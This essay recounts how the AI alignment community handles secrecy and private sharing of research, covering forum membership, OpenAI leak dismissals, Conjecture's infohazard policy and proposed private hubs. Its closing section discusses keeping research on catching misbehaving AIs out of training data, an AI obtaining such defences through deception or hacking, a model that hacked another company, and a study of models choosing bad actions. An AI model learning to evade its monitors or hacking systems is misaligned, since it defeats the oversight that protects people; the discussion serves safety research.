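In 2021, a doctoral student who worked on interpretability made a more detailed complaint in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The student reported applying three times and never getting a reply. A co-author who was already a member posted their long review of recent interpretability papers and had to handle all the comments and corrections, because the student could not respond on the site. When the co-author asked a moderator about membership for the student, the two learned that nobody was in charge of promoting people. The student argued that a forum with no published standards, where the only way to get an answer was through a friend, would look bad to other AI researchers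 and lose useful contributors.

A site moderator apologised and explained that the team did not respond to individual application forms, but kept the information for occasional rounds of invitations. Members were more like a journal's editors than its authors, because each could promote other people's work. The student's trouble with comments was partly due to a software fault, which the team would fix. The moderator also said that going through a friend had slowed things down, because a colleague had treated the messages as informal chat. The team usually answered messages sent through the site's help button within a day.

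The help button weakens the charge that applicants needed connections, but the student had never noticed it. No one had told the student what the standard was until this exchange. The moderators had considered the student and decided against admitting them. They would have wanted more papers of high relevance or excellent references, though the moderator conceded that the team might have a blind spot about interpretability.

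The moderator made the stronger case for the principle of a closed forum. Nearly all the researchers the team consulted before the launch said they would not take part in an open one. The moderator thought that people would be angry when trial memberships ended, and that explaining every rejection would take two or three full-time staff. The student answered that anyone may submit a paper to an academic conference, and that getting a safety paper into one had been easier than getting a post onto the Alignment Forum. The moderator pointed out that journals seldom let readers comment at all, while anyone could reply on LessWrong and hope for promotion. But a newcomer could easily miss this route, since even one person who had used the Alignment Forum for some time had not known that moderators regularly promoted comments from LessWrong.

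The moderator proposed testing a button that would send a post or comment for review, with a decision within three working days and one sentence of explanation. In 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reported that new members still had to earn "significant trust", and that working on alignment professionally was not enough to qualify for membership. The article also found that personal contacts still mattered a great deal. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, said it was much easier to deal with someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. The article did not look at private drafts, but researchers who think this way have good reason to keep sending theirs to the same few people.

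### Posts for logged-in readers

Effective altruists considered a weaker restriction for their discussion site, the EA Forum. Authors would be able to limit a post to logged-in users. This would keep candid discussion out of search results and away from casual visitors, without authors having to choose each reader.

One user objected that anyone can open an account, so the barrier would not stop anyone determined to get past it. It might even attract such people, since a journalist who saw a movement known for its openness start hiding some of its discussions would want to know why. Bostrom's warning about clumsy secrecy applies here too, although the journalist would be more likely to find something embarrassing than something dangerous.

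The user was more concerned that people would confuse two kinds of sensitive material. A movement can recover from a scandal over a political candidate or a large donation, but perhaps not from the release of information that makes a global catastrophe more likely. If members got used to relying on a login to protect potentially scandalous material, they might one day rely on it to protect dangerous information too. The user wanted separate procedures for real information hazards, and thought that private discussions should generally happen outside the EA Forum.

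Someone involved in running the site had thought about the feature for a while without reaching a decision. The site already had a milder option that it had not advertised. Authors could ask the moderators to keep a post out of search engine results. This makes a post harder to stumble upon but isn't presented as making it secret, so it largely avoids the user's objection about false security.

### The risk to laboratory staff

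For an independent researcher, the worst likely result of sharing a draft is that a reader passes it on. For an employee of an AI company, there is also the risk that their employer may call the sharing a leak. In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had fired him and another researcher for alleged leaking.

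Aschenbrenner gave his own account two months later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The year before, he had spent a day writing a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need as it approached AGI, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. He shared it for feedback with three outside researchers, as a Google Doc from his work account. He said this was "totally normal" at OpenAI at the time and happened constantly.

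Before sharing the document, he checked it for sensitive material. He removed a reference to a future computing cluster from the outsiders' copy, and outsiders could not open its link to some internal slides. Using a separate copy was sensible because a shared document's history can reveal what its author has cut, a risk the AI company Conjecture has advised its own staff about. He said that when he pressed OpenAI to name the confidential material, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was already public, since OpenAI had announced a four-year plan for superalignment a couple of months before he wrote the document.

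Aschenbrenner believed that the real cause was an internal memo he had written earlier, which argued that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or methods. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board and received a formal warning for doing so. He said that when OpenAI later dismissed him, its representatives told him that he would only have been warned over the document, not fired, if he had not already been warned over the memo.

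OpenAI disagreed and officially gave leaking as the reason, according to Goldman (2025) in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*. A spokesperson said that the security concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation", and that the company disputed many of his later claims about its security and how he came to leave.

The description of the document comes from Aschenbrenner, who had an interest in making it sound harmless. But OpenAI's reply mostly addressed its own motive and did not contradict what he said about the three readers or the custom of consulting outsiders. Other evidence suggests that the custom was ending. According to Transformer, OpenAI and other AI companies began to restrict what their staff could publish and post online from around 2022. One former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications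 and legal staff who reviewed papers and blog posts, mostly for how they would make the company look. Aschenbrenner may have been relying on a custom that his colleagues still followed but his managers no longer accepted.

His case also shows that informal sharing gives little protection to the person doing it. He had decided what was sensitive and who should read it without approval from anyone at OpenAI. The company later searched his digital records from his time there and found the document, which was by then more than six months old. By his account, it then accused him of being unforthcoming because he could not at first remember which outsiders had received it. Written approval or an access list would have settled the matter, but colleagues who swap drafts for comment rarely think to keep either.

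OpenAI took similar action in 2026, confirming on 1 October that it had parted ways with three people who worked on safety. Its statement, printed in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The statement did not mention an outside recipient, but *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly passed confidential information to an AI safety organisation.

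The reports do not identify the organisation or the information, so it is unclear whether this was another draft sent out for comments or something more serious. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* adds that one of the three had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, but does not connect the dismissals with that work. OpenAI had itself invited researchers from the two groups to its offices for six days that summer to investigate how one of its models came to hack another company.

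## Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

In July 2022, the London company Conjecture published rules that required a written access list for restricted work. Conjecture had started that March, with three founders and five employees, to work on alignment. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) reproduces the staff rules word for word, except for the details of computer security. Conjecture assigned each project a level of secrecy, unlike MIRI, which kept nearly everything private by default.

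Conjecture published the rules partly so that outsiders could hold it to them. It also hoped other organisations would adopt similar rules, because two groups could talk more freely if each knew what the other might pass on.

The rules covered only information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, so staff could not use them to hide something embarrassing. The clearest examples were code, techniques and theories for training networks faster, which would include the hypothetical researcher's training method. Conjecture also wanted to hide when it was using, or even interested in using, a *published* technique for faster training, because its interest might lead other people to take the technique more seriously.

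### Secret, private and public

Only people named on a written list could know a *secret*. The list could include outsiders. *Private* information could go to anyone in named groups, such as the staff of Conjecture and Redwood Research. Anyone could know *public* information, which included everything on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Conjecture still asked its staff to be discreet about public information.

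The private level had the vaguest limits. Conjecture called this a necessary evil because nobody had time to record every conversation. It told staff to make information secret or public, rather than private, where they could.

Every secret or private project had an access document, which listed who knew about it and which facts they could share more widely. Conjecture called these facts "whitelisted". The people who knew the secret had to agree on them in writing, and telling an outsider anything else about the project broke the rules, even if it was harmless. For the training method, the whitelist might include that models followed instructions better, but not that the method saved computing power. A whitelisted fact became private, not public, so nobody could put it in a blog post.

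Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, was its "appointed infohazard coordinator." He settled doubtful cases and knew about every secret and private project, so he knew everything the company was working on and everything it had chosen not to work on.

Conjecture preferred to restrict whole projects or collections of code, because staff can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred separate ideas. It accepted that this would hide more than necessary.

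Employees could tell colleagues that they had a secret project, but nothing more about it. This is close to what Jessica Taylor wished MIRI had allowed. The rest of the advice is harder to comply with. Ideally, only people who needed to know would learn how many secret projects existed or who was on them, and staff were supposed to avoid hinting at hazardous work. But if someone asked directly, they had to say that a policy stopped them from answering and explain why.

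### One project from secret to public

Suppose the researcher with the training method works at Conjecture. She and Leahy discuss what the project covers, what already exists in writing, who knows about it and who should. She can ask to make it secret, and Leahy has to agree unless he can show that the request is too complicated to accept immediately. The project would probably start as a secret anyway, since Conjecture wanted any new project that might conceivably advance capabilities to start that way. She then moves her notes to a folder that only the people on the list can open.

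Next, she wants another colleague to check her estimate of the savings. Anyone on the project can propose a new reader, first to the project leader and then to everyone on the list. If someone objects, Leahy decides. He can also veto a reader nobody objected to, but he should do so only if he knows something the others don't.

The project can become private only if every member and Leahy agree. Before telling someone in one of the named groups, the researcher checks whether anybody else in that group already knows. She discusses the hazards with the new reader, explains which groups have access, and afterwards tells her colleagues at Conjecture what she shared.

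To make it public, she again needs every member's agreement, along with that of a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Hubinger and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, but none had yet confirmed. On a joint project, both organisations would choose someone they trusted to judge the matter.

A reader of the forum copy of Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* pointed out that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it. MIRI's requirement of unanimous support had the same effect. The reader called this a minor bug in Conjecture's policy and suggested a rule that became stricter more slowly as the group grew. The reader also meant the rule to give very small groups less power, since two people could otherwise move a project out of secrecy with only Leahy's consent.

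Leahy could overrule an objection to adding a reader, but not an objection to moving the whole project from secret to private. Adding people one at a time would therefore often be easier than changing the level. A project could gain many readers while remaining officially secret, and a group that large would rarely agree to release anything.

Making a project more secret was possible but awkward. Conjecture told staff to treat anything public as permanently public. Anyone who wanted to make a private project secret had to persuade Leahy, then get everyone who already knew about it to read the policy and add them to the list. Trying to hide something could also draw attention to it.

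### The arithmetic of leaks

Conjecture defended these restrictions with a short calculation. If each of $n$ people keeps all the company's secrets with probability $p$, the chance that nobody leaks is

$$p^n$$

With 30 people, the chance that everyone keeps a secret is 74% if each person is 99% reliable, 21% at 95% and 4% at 90%. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company would leak. That is a fair conclusion at 95% or 90% reliability, but at 99% a secret would probably be kept. The percentages were illustrations, and Conjecture offered no data on how reliable its staff were.

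Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that people leak independently, which is unlikely to be quite true because colleagues have the same training and habits. Suppose a company is equally likely to be careful, with everyone 99% reliable, or careless, with everyone 91% reliable. Each person is still 95% reliable on average, but the chance that none of the 30 leaks rises from 21% to 40%, because the leaks are concentrated in the careless case. A large group can also make leaks more likely than the formula implies, since people who think that everybody already knows a secret may take less trouble to keep it.

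If the assumption holds, the chance of at least one leak grows like this:

| Readers | Each 99% reliable | Each 95% reliable | Each 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 96% |

Each new reader adds less risk than the one before, a point Conjecture did not address. If each reader keeps the secret with probability $p$, the $n$th reader adds $p^{n-1}(1-p)$, the chance that everyone before them has kept the secret and they do not. At 95% reliability, the first reader adds 5 percentage points and the thirtieth adds about 1.1, because there is already a 77% chance that at least one of the first 29 has leaked it.

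This can make sharing with a medium-sized group worse than sharing with a small or large one. Suppose a leak does 100 units of harm and each reader contributes 2 units of benefit by finding mistakes or building on the work. Sharing with five people then has a net expected loss of about 13 units, and sharing with 20 has a loss of about 24, but sharing with 50 has a gain of about 8. Sharing with 20 people carries most of the risk of sharing with 50 but brings less than half the benefit. An author in this position should share with nobody or with a great many people.

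In practice, though, readers are not equally useful, since the first two or three probably catch the worst mistakes. If each reader has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, each new reader adds 5% less risk than the one before. If their usefulness falls faster than that, and the first reader was worth the risk, a small group is best. The calculation also treats the first leak as doing all the harm. If a second leak reaches another competitor and does just as much damage, the thirtieth reader adds as much risk as the first.

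Differences in reliability matter even more. If 29 readers are 99% reliable and the thirtieth is only 50% reliable, the chance of a leak is 63%, compared with 26% if all 30 are 99% reliable. The one unreliable reader adds as much risk as 69 readers who are 99% reliable. If an author admits the most reliable people first, later readers may add more risk than earlier ones. Ten people at 99% have about a 10% chance of leaking, and an eleventh at 80% adds another 18 points. It may then be sensible to stop at ten, even though a medium-sized group looked like a poor choice when everyone was equally reliable.

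The formula doesn't include a time period, although Conjecture noted elsewhere that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret for one year, ten people have about an 8% chance of keeping it for five years.

### Leaks, mistakes and Google Docs

Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the policy. Anyone who deliberately broke it, including senior managers, would lose their job immediately. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, and the people who knew the secret could see how he had reached his decision. If Leahy was the suspect, Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder and next in line as coordinator, would decide instead, perhaps with help from the trusted outsiders.

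A company cannot fire an outside reader for leaking its research. Conjecture admitted that trust between organisations depended mostly on the fear of a permanently ruined reputation. It thought this was enough because the alignment field was small.

Conjecture promised to be lenient about honest mistakes, especially in the first few months, and asked staff to report them quickly so that it could improve the rules. An employee who revealed a secret in conversation was supposed to speak to the project leader and Leahy before going back to the people who had heard it. Consulting them first guards against the clumsy secrecy that Bostrom warned about.

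The advice for chance meetings was stricter. If a researcher from elsewhere mentioned an exciting idea close to a secret project, the employee could listen but not discuss the project, even if the two might never meet again. Getting permission took time, and Conjecture described the delay as an advantage. Such a delay prevents hasty disclosures, but it also rules out the unplanned conversations in which researchers often discover that someone else has already solved their problem.

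Conjecture asked people to share secret and private information by speaking by default, because written messages leave copies, often without the writer noticing. A Google Doc's history could also leak information, so Conjecture told staff who had to share a document with another organisation to send a view-only copy, whose history the reader could not open, and to give access to specific people instead of anyone with the link. These precautions were mainly against accidents, and Conjecture left defence against spies to later policies.

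Speaking instead of writing also makes it harder for others to repeat the work. Conjecture allowed written material in restricted folders, so this affects people on the project less than outsiders who only hear about the work in conversation.

The policy also advised staff not to share secrets with their romantic partners. Conjecture argued that an employee who does this makes every colleague rely on that partner's discretion, and must then rely on the discretion of every colleague's partner. If ten people on a project each told a partner, and everyone had a 95% chance of keeping the secret, the chance of a leak would rise from 40% to 64%.

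### The strain of keeping secrets

Most of Conjecture's employees were young, many had moved to London from other countries, and their colleagues provided much of their social life. Conjecture recognised that this would make it hard for them to stop talking about their work. It first responded rather harshly, saying that the difficulty reflected the seriousness of the situation, that trying to ease it might make things worse, and that by default Conjecture should avoid employing people who struggled to keep secrets.

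Conjecture then conceded that it could not select staff so carefully. Most people cannot predict how well they will keep a secret, so asking them beforehand helps little. It also thought that someone who felt stressed or isolated was more likely to talk. It was most worried about people whose main project was secret, long-running or frightening, and those whose close friends were not on the list.

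Conjecture suggested giving such people some open work as well, or putting colleagues who already confided in each other on the same secret project. It also suggested telling a trusted person the outline of a project, without the technical details, so that its members had someone to talk to. Conjecture did not promise to do any of this, but two employees volunteered to listen to anyone who would rather not take a concern to the senior managers.

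The confidant is one more person who could leak the secret, but is probably worth having. Suppose five people share a secret and each is 95% reliable. Adding a sixth who is equally reliable raises the chance of a leak from about 23% to 26%. If having someone to talk to makes each of the original five one percentage point more reliable, the chance falls back to about 23%, and any larger improvement lowers it further.

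Conjecture also wanted staff to be able to keep something secret without having to justify themselves or annoying their colleagues, and it did not want access to become a mark of status. A junior engineer might know things that a senior one did not. This is a good aim, and a written rule probably helps, since an employee can blame the policy when refusing to answer. Stopping people from feeling left out is much harder. Taylor's experience at MIRI suggests that they notice which colleagues have stopped talking to them.

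### Criticism from readers

Most comments on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* were friendly, and the most detailed criticism was about speed. One commenter opposed consensus decisions in any organisation that had to move fast, and wanted one person to own each decision, perhaps with a veto if enough colleagues objected. The commenter also expected consulting outsiders to take months, not the days the company had planned for, and suggested that outside reviewers promise in advance to vote within a fixed time, such as a month.

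The same commenter noticed that Leahy had no deadlines of his own. A busy coordinator can hold up every project, and researchers may stop asking to show their work to people who could have helped. The commenter proposed a same-day answer to any question about sharing a private project, an answer within two days to a request to add someone to a secret one, and an opinion within five working days on changing a project's level. The commenter also wanted any approved change to be under way within two weeks of the request.

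Deadlines seem like an easy improvement, at least for questions about sharing. They would be riskier for decisions to publish, because a coordinator who ran out of time might approve something he did not understand. Treating a missed deadline as a refusal that he had to explain could prevent this.

The commenter also worried that Leahy, as the only person who knew all the secrets, would have nobody with whom to discuss the company's whole strategy. The commenter suggested telling a second person everything. If that person is 95% reliable, this adds at most 5 percentage points to the risk of each secret leaking. That seems a reasonable risk to take to have someone who can tell the chief executive that he is wrong.

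Another reader recommended that the company prepare approved statements about its work and let staff rehearse them. They would then have something better to say than "I can't talk about that", and colleagues could check the wording for hints beforehand. The reader acknowledged that the collected statements would be highly sensitive.

### Conjecture after 2022

One commenter asked for a report on the policy after six months, but suspected that a full answer might leak information. Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* came out in November 2022, four months after the policy. It confirmed that the rules were binding on all employees. Many people had praised them, but no other organisation had publicly adopted anything similar, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. By then, the hope that shared rules would make it easier for organisations to talk to one another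 had largely not been met.

The retrospective does not report how many projects were secret, whether anything had leaked or how long decisions took, so it gives little idea of how the procedures worked in practice. Conjecture was frank about its research, saying that most of it had made no meaningful progress on alignment. It blamed some of the delay in publishing on polishing work too much, partly for fear of embarrassment. It now planned to publish faster and expected some of the results to be imperfect or even stupid, but would keep hazardous information restricted as before. This fits the policy's original distinction between danger and embarrassment, which the company had evidently struggled to apply.

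In 2023 two anonymous critics in effective altruism published a long attack on Conjecture. They thought its secrecy rules were fairly ordinary, similar to those of hedge funds and classified research projects, but stricter than they would have recommended for an AI company. They worried mainly about Leahy's power. Employees who could not see most of the company's work could not judge its strategy, and might not know whether they were contributing to the dangers they had joined to prevent. The critics also pointed out that Leahy, or a majority of the owners, could abandon the policy at any time.

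The concern about power is serious, although the critics said they did not know how much of Conjecture's work was secret. If nearly all of it was open to employees, Leahy's special access would have mattered little.

The critics also found it hard to assess Conjecture's new research programme, "cognitive emulation", because the company was withholding details under the policy. The programme aimed to build AI systems that reasoned in limited, humanlike ways, so that people could understand how they reached their answers. The critics suggested showing the hazardous details to a few trusted safety researchers. Conjecture's rules already allowed this, since the company could add those researchers to the list of people allowed to know a secret.

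Another forum member was disappointed by most of Conjecture's public research, but could not tell whether the cause was the secrecy rules, the usual problems of a new company or the difficulty of the subject. Outsiders had the same trouble with MIRI.

Conjecture called the critics' article a "hit piece". It said it had discussed its plans in a confidential channel in August 2022 with a funder's team and about 15 people who helped distribute the funder's money. It believed that most of the article came from those discussions, and that either a participant had leaked them or one of the critics had taken part. The critics replied that more than 90% of the article drew on public information and their own impressions, but they removed two details in response.

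The disputed material concerned strategy, which the secrecy policy did not cover. Still, Conjecture had relied on the fear of a ruined reputation to keep outsiders quiet, and in this case it could not name the person it suspected. A leak is also not very surprising under Conjecture's own formula, which gives a 54% chance that at least one of 15 people will talk if each is 95% reliable.

In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against developing AI systems that could cause human extinction. The 2022 policy set no expiry date for secrets and made no provision for the company closing. Under its rules, a former employee who wanted to publish a secret project would still need the agreement of everyone who had worked on it.

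## Proposals for a shared private research platform

*Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (2022), by the pseudonymous independent researcher porby, proposed an online hub for work that was not obviously safe to publish. The hub would be open to trusted people from any organisation or none. Conjecture hoped that organisations with similar secrecy rules would talk to one another more freely, but this would not have helped a researcher who belonged to none. Researchers already shared Google Docs with one another, but porby thought it would be difficult to extend this practice safely beyond a small circle.

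### Three people in need of a reader

The proposal began with three imaginary users. One is an independent researcher who accidentally discovers a trick that makes language models learn much faster. A small model trained on the researcher's own workstation predicts text better than one of OpenAI's large models and does well on tests of helpfulness and honesty. The trick might help safety work, but telling the wrong person could bring advanced AI much closer, and the researcher has no trusted contacts in the field. The example is deliberately exaggerated but otherwise closely resembles the training method from the beginning of this account.

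Another independent researcher wants to start a project that draws on published work that most people who build powerful AI have probably not noticed. Asking about it on a public forum might bring it to their attention, but without asking, the researcher can't find out whether someone has already done the project or whether the plan is any good.

The last user works at a large technology company, where colleagues have found something that matters for alignment. The company won't pursue it because it doesn't make products more capable, and won't release it because it might reveal future products. The employee finds some support inside the company but no secure way to share the relevant part, and gives up.

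A website could help the two independent researchers a good deal. The employee mainly needs the company's permission, and a secure website helps only if it makes the company's managers less nervous.

### A hub with organisers

Submitting work to the hub would be easier than reading it. Users could submit anything from a question to a full paper with its data and code, and set the minimum access level needed to read each item. Every reader would need approval, and only a handful of people would see the most sensitive items. Readers would also sign confidentiality contracts, since large companies would want a legal guarantee as well as good computer security.

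In porby's proposal, read permissions could follow any pattern, because a simple hierarchy in which each reader sees everything below their level would not work. A company might be willing to show a document to an academic but not to a rival's employee, however much the field trusts that employee.

Such permissions make it hard for users to find one another, since two people working on the same idea may be unable to see or search for each other's work. The hub would therefore need organisers with wide access to monitor new work, offer guidance and put the right people in touch. The proposal assumed the organisers could manage this because the field was tiny, but expected them to become a bottleneck if the field grew.

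The organisers' work could grow faster than the number of submissions. To notice every overlap, an organiser has to compare each new item with all the earlier ones, which means 1,225 pairs for 50 items and 19,900 for 200. An organiser with a good memory can do this faster, but only after reading nearly everything. If four organisers each read a different quarter of the items, only about a quarter of the related pairs will have both items read by the same person. Dividing the reading limits what any one organiser could leak, but the organisers will miss most of the connections they are there to make.

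The researcher with the training method could use this hub even if she knew nobody. She would submit a description, restrict it to the highest level and wait for an organiser who understood why it mattered and knew which safety team could use it. But the people best able to check her estimate of the savings are probably engineers at AI companies, whom she wants to exclude, so she would most likely get sensible advice from one well-informed person but no independent test of the result.

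### Reader lists chosen by the author

A blogger who wrote about alignment wanted something more modest, perhaps as a feature of LessWrong. Authors would choose which people or groups could read each post, and a small warning sign would appear beside its title. The blogger would have trusted Yudkowsky with any of these posts, but did not feel able to keep sending private messages with links to him and everyone else they trusted.

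Authors might select a ready-made group of readers, such as MIRI staff or everyone allowed to post on the Alignment Forum. A single "trusted" label would not have been enough, because someone who writes a post that the field's leading researchers should read is not necessarily a suitable reader for everything those researchers write.

LessWrong already had the beginnings of such a platform. According to *LW Update 2018-07-27 Sharing Drafts* (2018), authors could share an unpublished draft with specific users, who could comment on it. The developers left notifications and easy sharing with groups for later. One user had to edit a web address by hand to find a shared draft.

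With reader lists, the researcher needs no organiser, but she has to know whom to choose. A Google Doc would work just as well for sharing with two friends. If she chooses a large group, she depends on whoever decides its membership, and someone who joins next year may be able to read about her method. She also can't see work that other authors haven't shared with her, so porby's second researcher could not rely on this design to find out whether a project was redundant.

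### One shared workspace

In January 2023, another forum writer proposed a single private workspace run by an AI safety laboratory or a consortium of them. Outside researchers would sign an agreement covering confidentiality, competition and publishing. They would be unpaid and report to nobody, but they could read everything in the workspace, much as employees of a small company can read its internal chat and shared folders.

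The writer worried that AI research was becoming private, and that outsiders might be studying outdated models or repeating safety work that a laboratory had finished but not shared. The host would provide some legal and technical support and in return would, in effect, get a larger research group. American laboratories could also work with people abroad whom they could not hire quickly because of visa delays.

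The writer saw that few people might join. Academics need to publish, and some of the remaining independent researchers were not very committed or not very able. A consortium would solve this by bringing in the laboratories' own staff, but would also greatly increase the number of possible leakers. By Conjecture's formula, if 100 people are each 99% reliable, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them leaks. At 95% reliability, a leak is almost certain. The risk may be acceptable for the "mildly" hazardous discussions the workspace was meant for.

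A shared platform would not be acceptable for the training method, because the researcher would be showing it to every laboratory in the consortium at once. A promise not to disclose the method would not stop a laboratory from using it. The writer also thought that safety laboratories should become AGI laboratories, because promising alignment research was often inseparable from research that made AI more capable. If they did, some of the researcher's readers would have an obvious use for a method that cut their computing costs by a third.

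A supporter of interpretability research suggested that members of a network spanning several organisations share their findings freely and promise not to use them to advance AI capabilities. A researcher who shares sensitive work needs this promise, but she would have trouble checking that anyone kept it, since outsiders seldom know where a company's engineers got an idea.

### An encrypted forum

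A later forum post urged people to stop publishing ideas about AI, but conceded that there was no infrastructure for sharing them privately. One commenter offered to build a copy of the Alignment Forum that encrypted every post. Each member would have a public key, which anyone could use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key to decrypt it. Authors would list the public keys of their chosen readers, and their own computers would encrypt the post before sending it. The server would never hold readable text, so a thief who copied everything on it could not read the posts.

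Someone else thought this was too ambitious for a first version, because people lose their keys. Everyone this person knew who had used a particular encrypted chat service had lost theirs. The commenter answered that Signal, an encrypted messaging app, had worked well. The other person replied that Signal doesn't try to carry old messages over to a new session, so its users would not notice the problem. Losing keys matters more for a research archive than for a chat, since readers may want a document again years later.

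Encryption would protect the training method from a break-in, but readers could still copy the text after opening it. The researcher would still have to know whose keys to list. The forum's operators could not see what anyone had written, so they could not act as organisers unless she made them readers too.

### The search for volunteers

After publishing the proposal, porby discussed it with about a dozen people in the field. They thought it might be useful if it were widely adopted, but it did not solve a problem any of them had. Nobody was enthusiastic about becoming an organiser. The alternative, paying highly trusted, well-informed people to coordinate research instead of doing it, seemed a questionable use of their time. There was also reason to think that staff at large organisations would submit only what they would have published anyway.

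Twelve lukewarm replies are good evidence against a large supply of volunteers, but not against finding one or two. If a quarter of people like those who replied were willing to volunteer, the chance of finding none among 12 would be about 3%. If a tenth were willing, it would be 28%.

The replies are weaker evidence of how many people would have used the hub, because people who are easy to identify and contact probably have colleagues to consult, while the isolated researchers in porby's examples are hard to survey. One such newcomer did comment, a few days into this kind of research and afraid of wasting time on useless ideas. They were willing to post daily progress in a private chat channel but didn't know whom to invite, since the channel would also contain potentially harmful ideas.

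porby advised getting to know people through training programmes, grants or polite private messages, or else avoiding questionable topics, as porby had done several times. Another idea was a simple register of people willing to answer occasional questions. The register would probably have given this newcomer most of what the hub could, for a small fraction of the effort.

The writer who wanted a shared workspace disagreed with porby's reading of the replies, arguing that the problem was collective, so it mattered little whether a hub solved any one researcher's difficulties. The writer also thought a workspace would be simpler, because everyone in it could see everything and make their own connections without volunteers to connect them. The writer could not imagine it going unused, because at least three people had been frustrated enough to write posts about the problem, readers had agreed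 with them, and another researcher had described the same trouble in private.

The point about a collective problem is correct, and porby accepted it, but each person still decides whether joining is worth the trouble. Three posts and some sympathetic comments show that people wanted a private place to exist, but not that enough of them would put unpublished work there. The workspace would end the organisers' daily reading, but somebody would still have to choose members, draft the contract and persuade a laboratory to host it.

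### Trust, law and theft

A commenter on the blogger's proposal instinctively worried about the social effects of an official list of trusted people. The Alignment Forum's history suggests the worry was justified. Membership there gives people only the right to post, yet the way the moderators chose members caused resentment. A list that controlled access to important unpublished research would matter far more to people's careers. Separate lists for each project, like Conjecture's, avoid a public ranking, but they don't help a stranger who is on none of them.

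Employees of competing firms also face a legal difficulty. A company may regard someone who has signed another organisation's confidentiality contract as "tainted", because if that person later builds something similar to what they read about, the idea's owner could accuse the company of copying it. A cautious employer might therefore forbid its staff to join the hub, or keep members away from related projects. The hub's contracts would need careful drafting, and porby did not suggest any wording.

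A platform that holds many people's secrets is also an obvious target for thieves. The proposal's answer was that the hub would hold alignment research that overlapped with capabilities a little too much for publication, not a "repository of doom", and that anyone who wanted an AI company's secrets could more easily hire one of its senior people than steal them. This is reasonable for ordinary submissions, but a result like the one in porby's first example would be worth stealing, and whoever found it would have the most reason to use the hub. LessWrong would have been a poor host, since it could not keep out even a determined individual, according to someone who helped run the site.

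Another forum user suggested tracking who reads each post. Members would see only a title and summary until they declared that they were going to read the post, and their declarations would be visible to the author and other members. If someone opened an unusual number of posts, the system would freeze their access until other members had talked to them. This might catch a spy trying to copy the whole archive, but a patient one could take screenshots at an ordinary reading pace. One participant in the same discussion thought the difficulty might be unavoidable, because a community large enough to matter attracts spies, and dividing it tightly enough to stop them would leave it too lifeless to solve alignment. The same person later softened this view, saying that nobody had yet tried a system that tracked all reading.

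Finally, a private outlet might encourage people to do risky research that they would otherwise have dropped. In porby's view, these would be the people who had worried most about publishing, and their work would do less harm in private. Some of it might also be necessary. For example, a proof about what a certain type of AI system can compute could help safety researchers but also show which designs are most powerful. This is a good reply if the research stays private, but a leak would release some research that nobody would have done without the platform.

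### AI systems as readers

One reader instead wanted the hub to keep research on catching misbehaving AIs out of training data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text, so a future AI could learn from a published paper how people plan to catch it. The reader wanted to keep such work in an encrypted library, on computers without an internet connection, or on paper.

porby agreed that sensitive material was worth keeping out of easily copied text because this took little effort, but did not want to make the hub much harder to use to achieve it. porby argued that an AI able to exploit the research could probably also get a copy through deception or hacking, so further precautions would help only if the AI was not already extremely dangerous without the research. The reader answered that even a small improvement in the odds was worth having. Secrecy also works better if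 it begins before publication, since people quote and discuss a published paper in many places that a filter will miss.

Another LessWrong user later asked for a way to keep public posts out of training data. The site could add a marker asking developers to exclude a page, or make the page harder for bots to read. Critics doubted that companies would respect such requests, and feared that authors would rely on them and post things they should have kept private. The user had proposed the option only for posts that people would have published anyway. An AI with internet access could still look up such a post while working, but the user thought it would then be more likely to reveal this in its written reasoning, where people could notice.

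Another concern is that writing about dangerous AI teaches models to behave dangerously, which the researcher Alex Turner called "self-fulfilling misalignment". The 2025 forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* lists this among the possible reasons for not publishing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training several fairly small models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action for an AI assistant in a series of difficult situations.

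The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI reduced the rate to 31%, while keeping that text and adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced it to 9%. The invented documents described situations like those in the questions, which might have made the test too easy. But the pattern was the same on a separate set of questions with no matching documents, where the rates were 40%, 22% and 6%.

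These results give only weak support to keeping safety research private. The filter flagged about 9% of the training text, including fiction about evil machines, and no research platform could remove that much. Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones, and developers can do that without anyone hiding a paper. The experiment did not test the concern of porby's reader about what an AI might learn of people's defences.

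Leaving text out of training makes more sense when the knowledge is dangerous in itself. Researchers from the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute studied this approach for biological weapons. In *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, Goldman (2025) summarised their advice as not teaching AI how to make such weapons.

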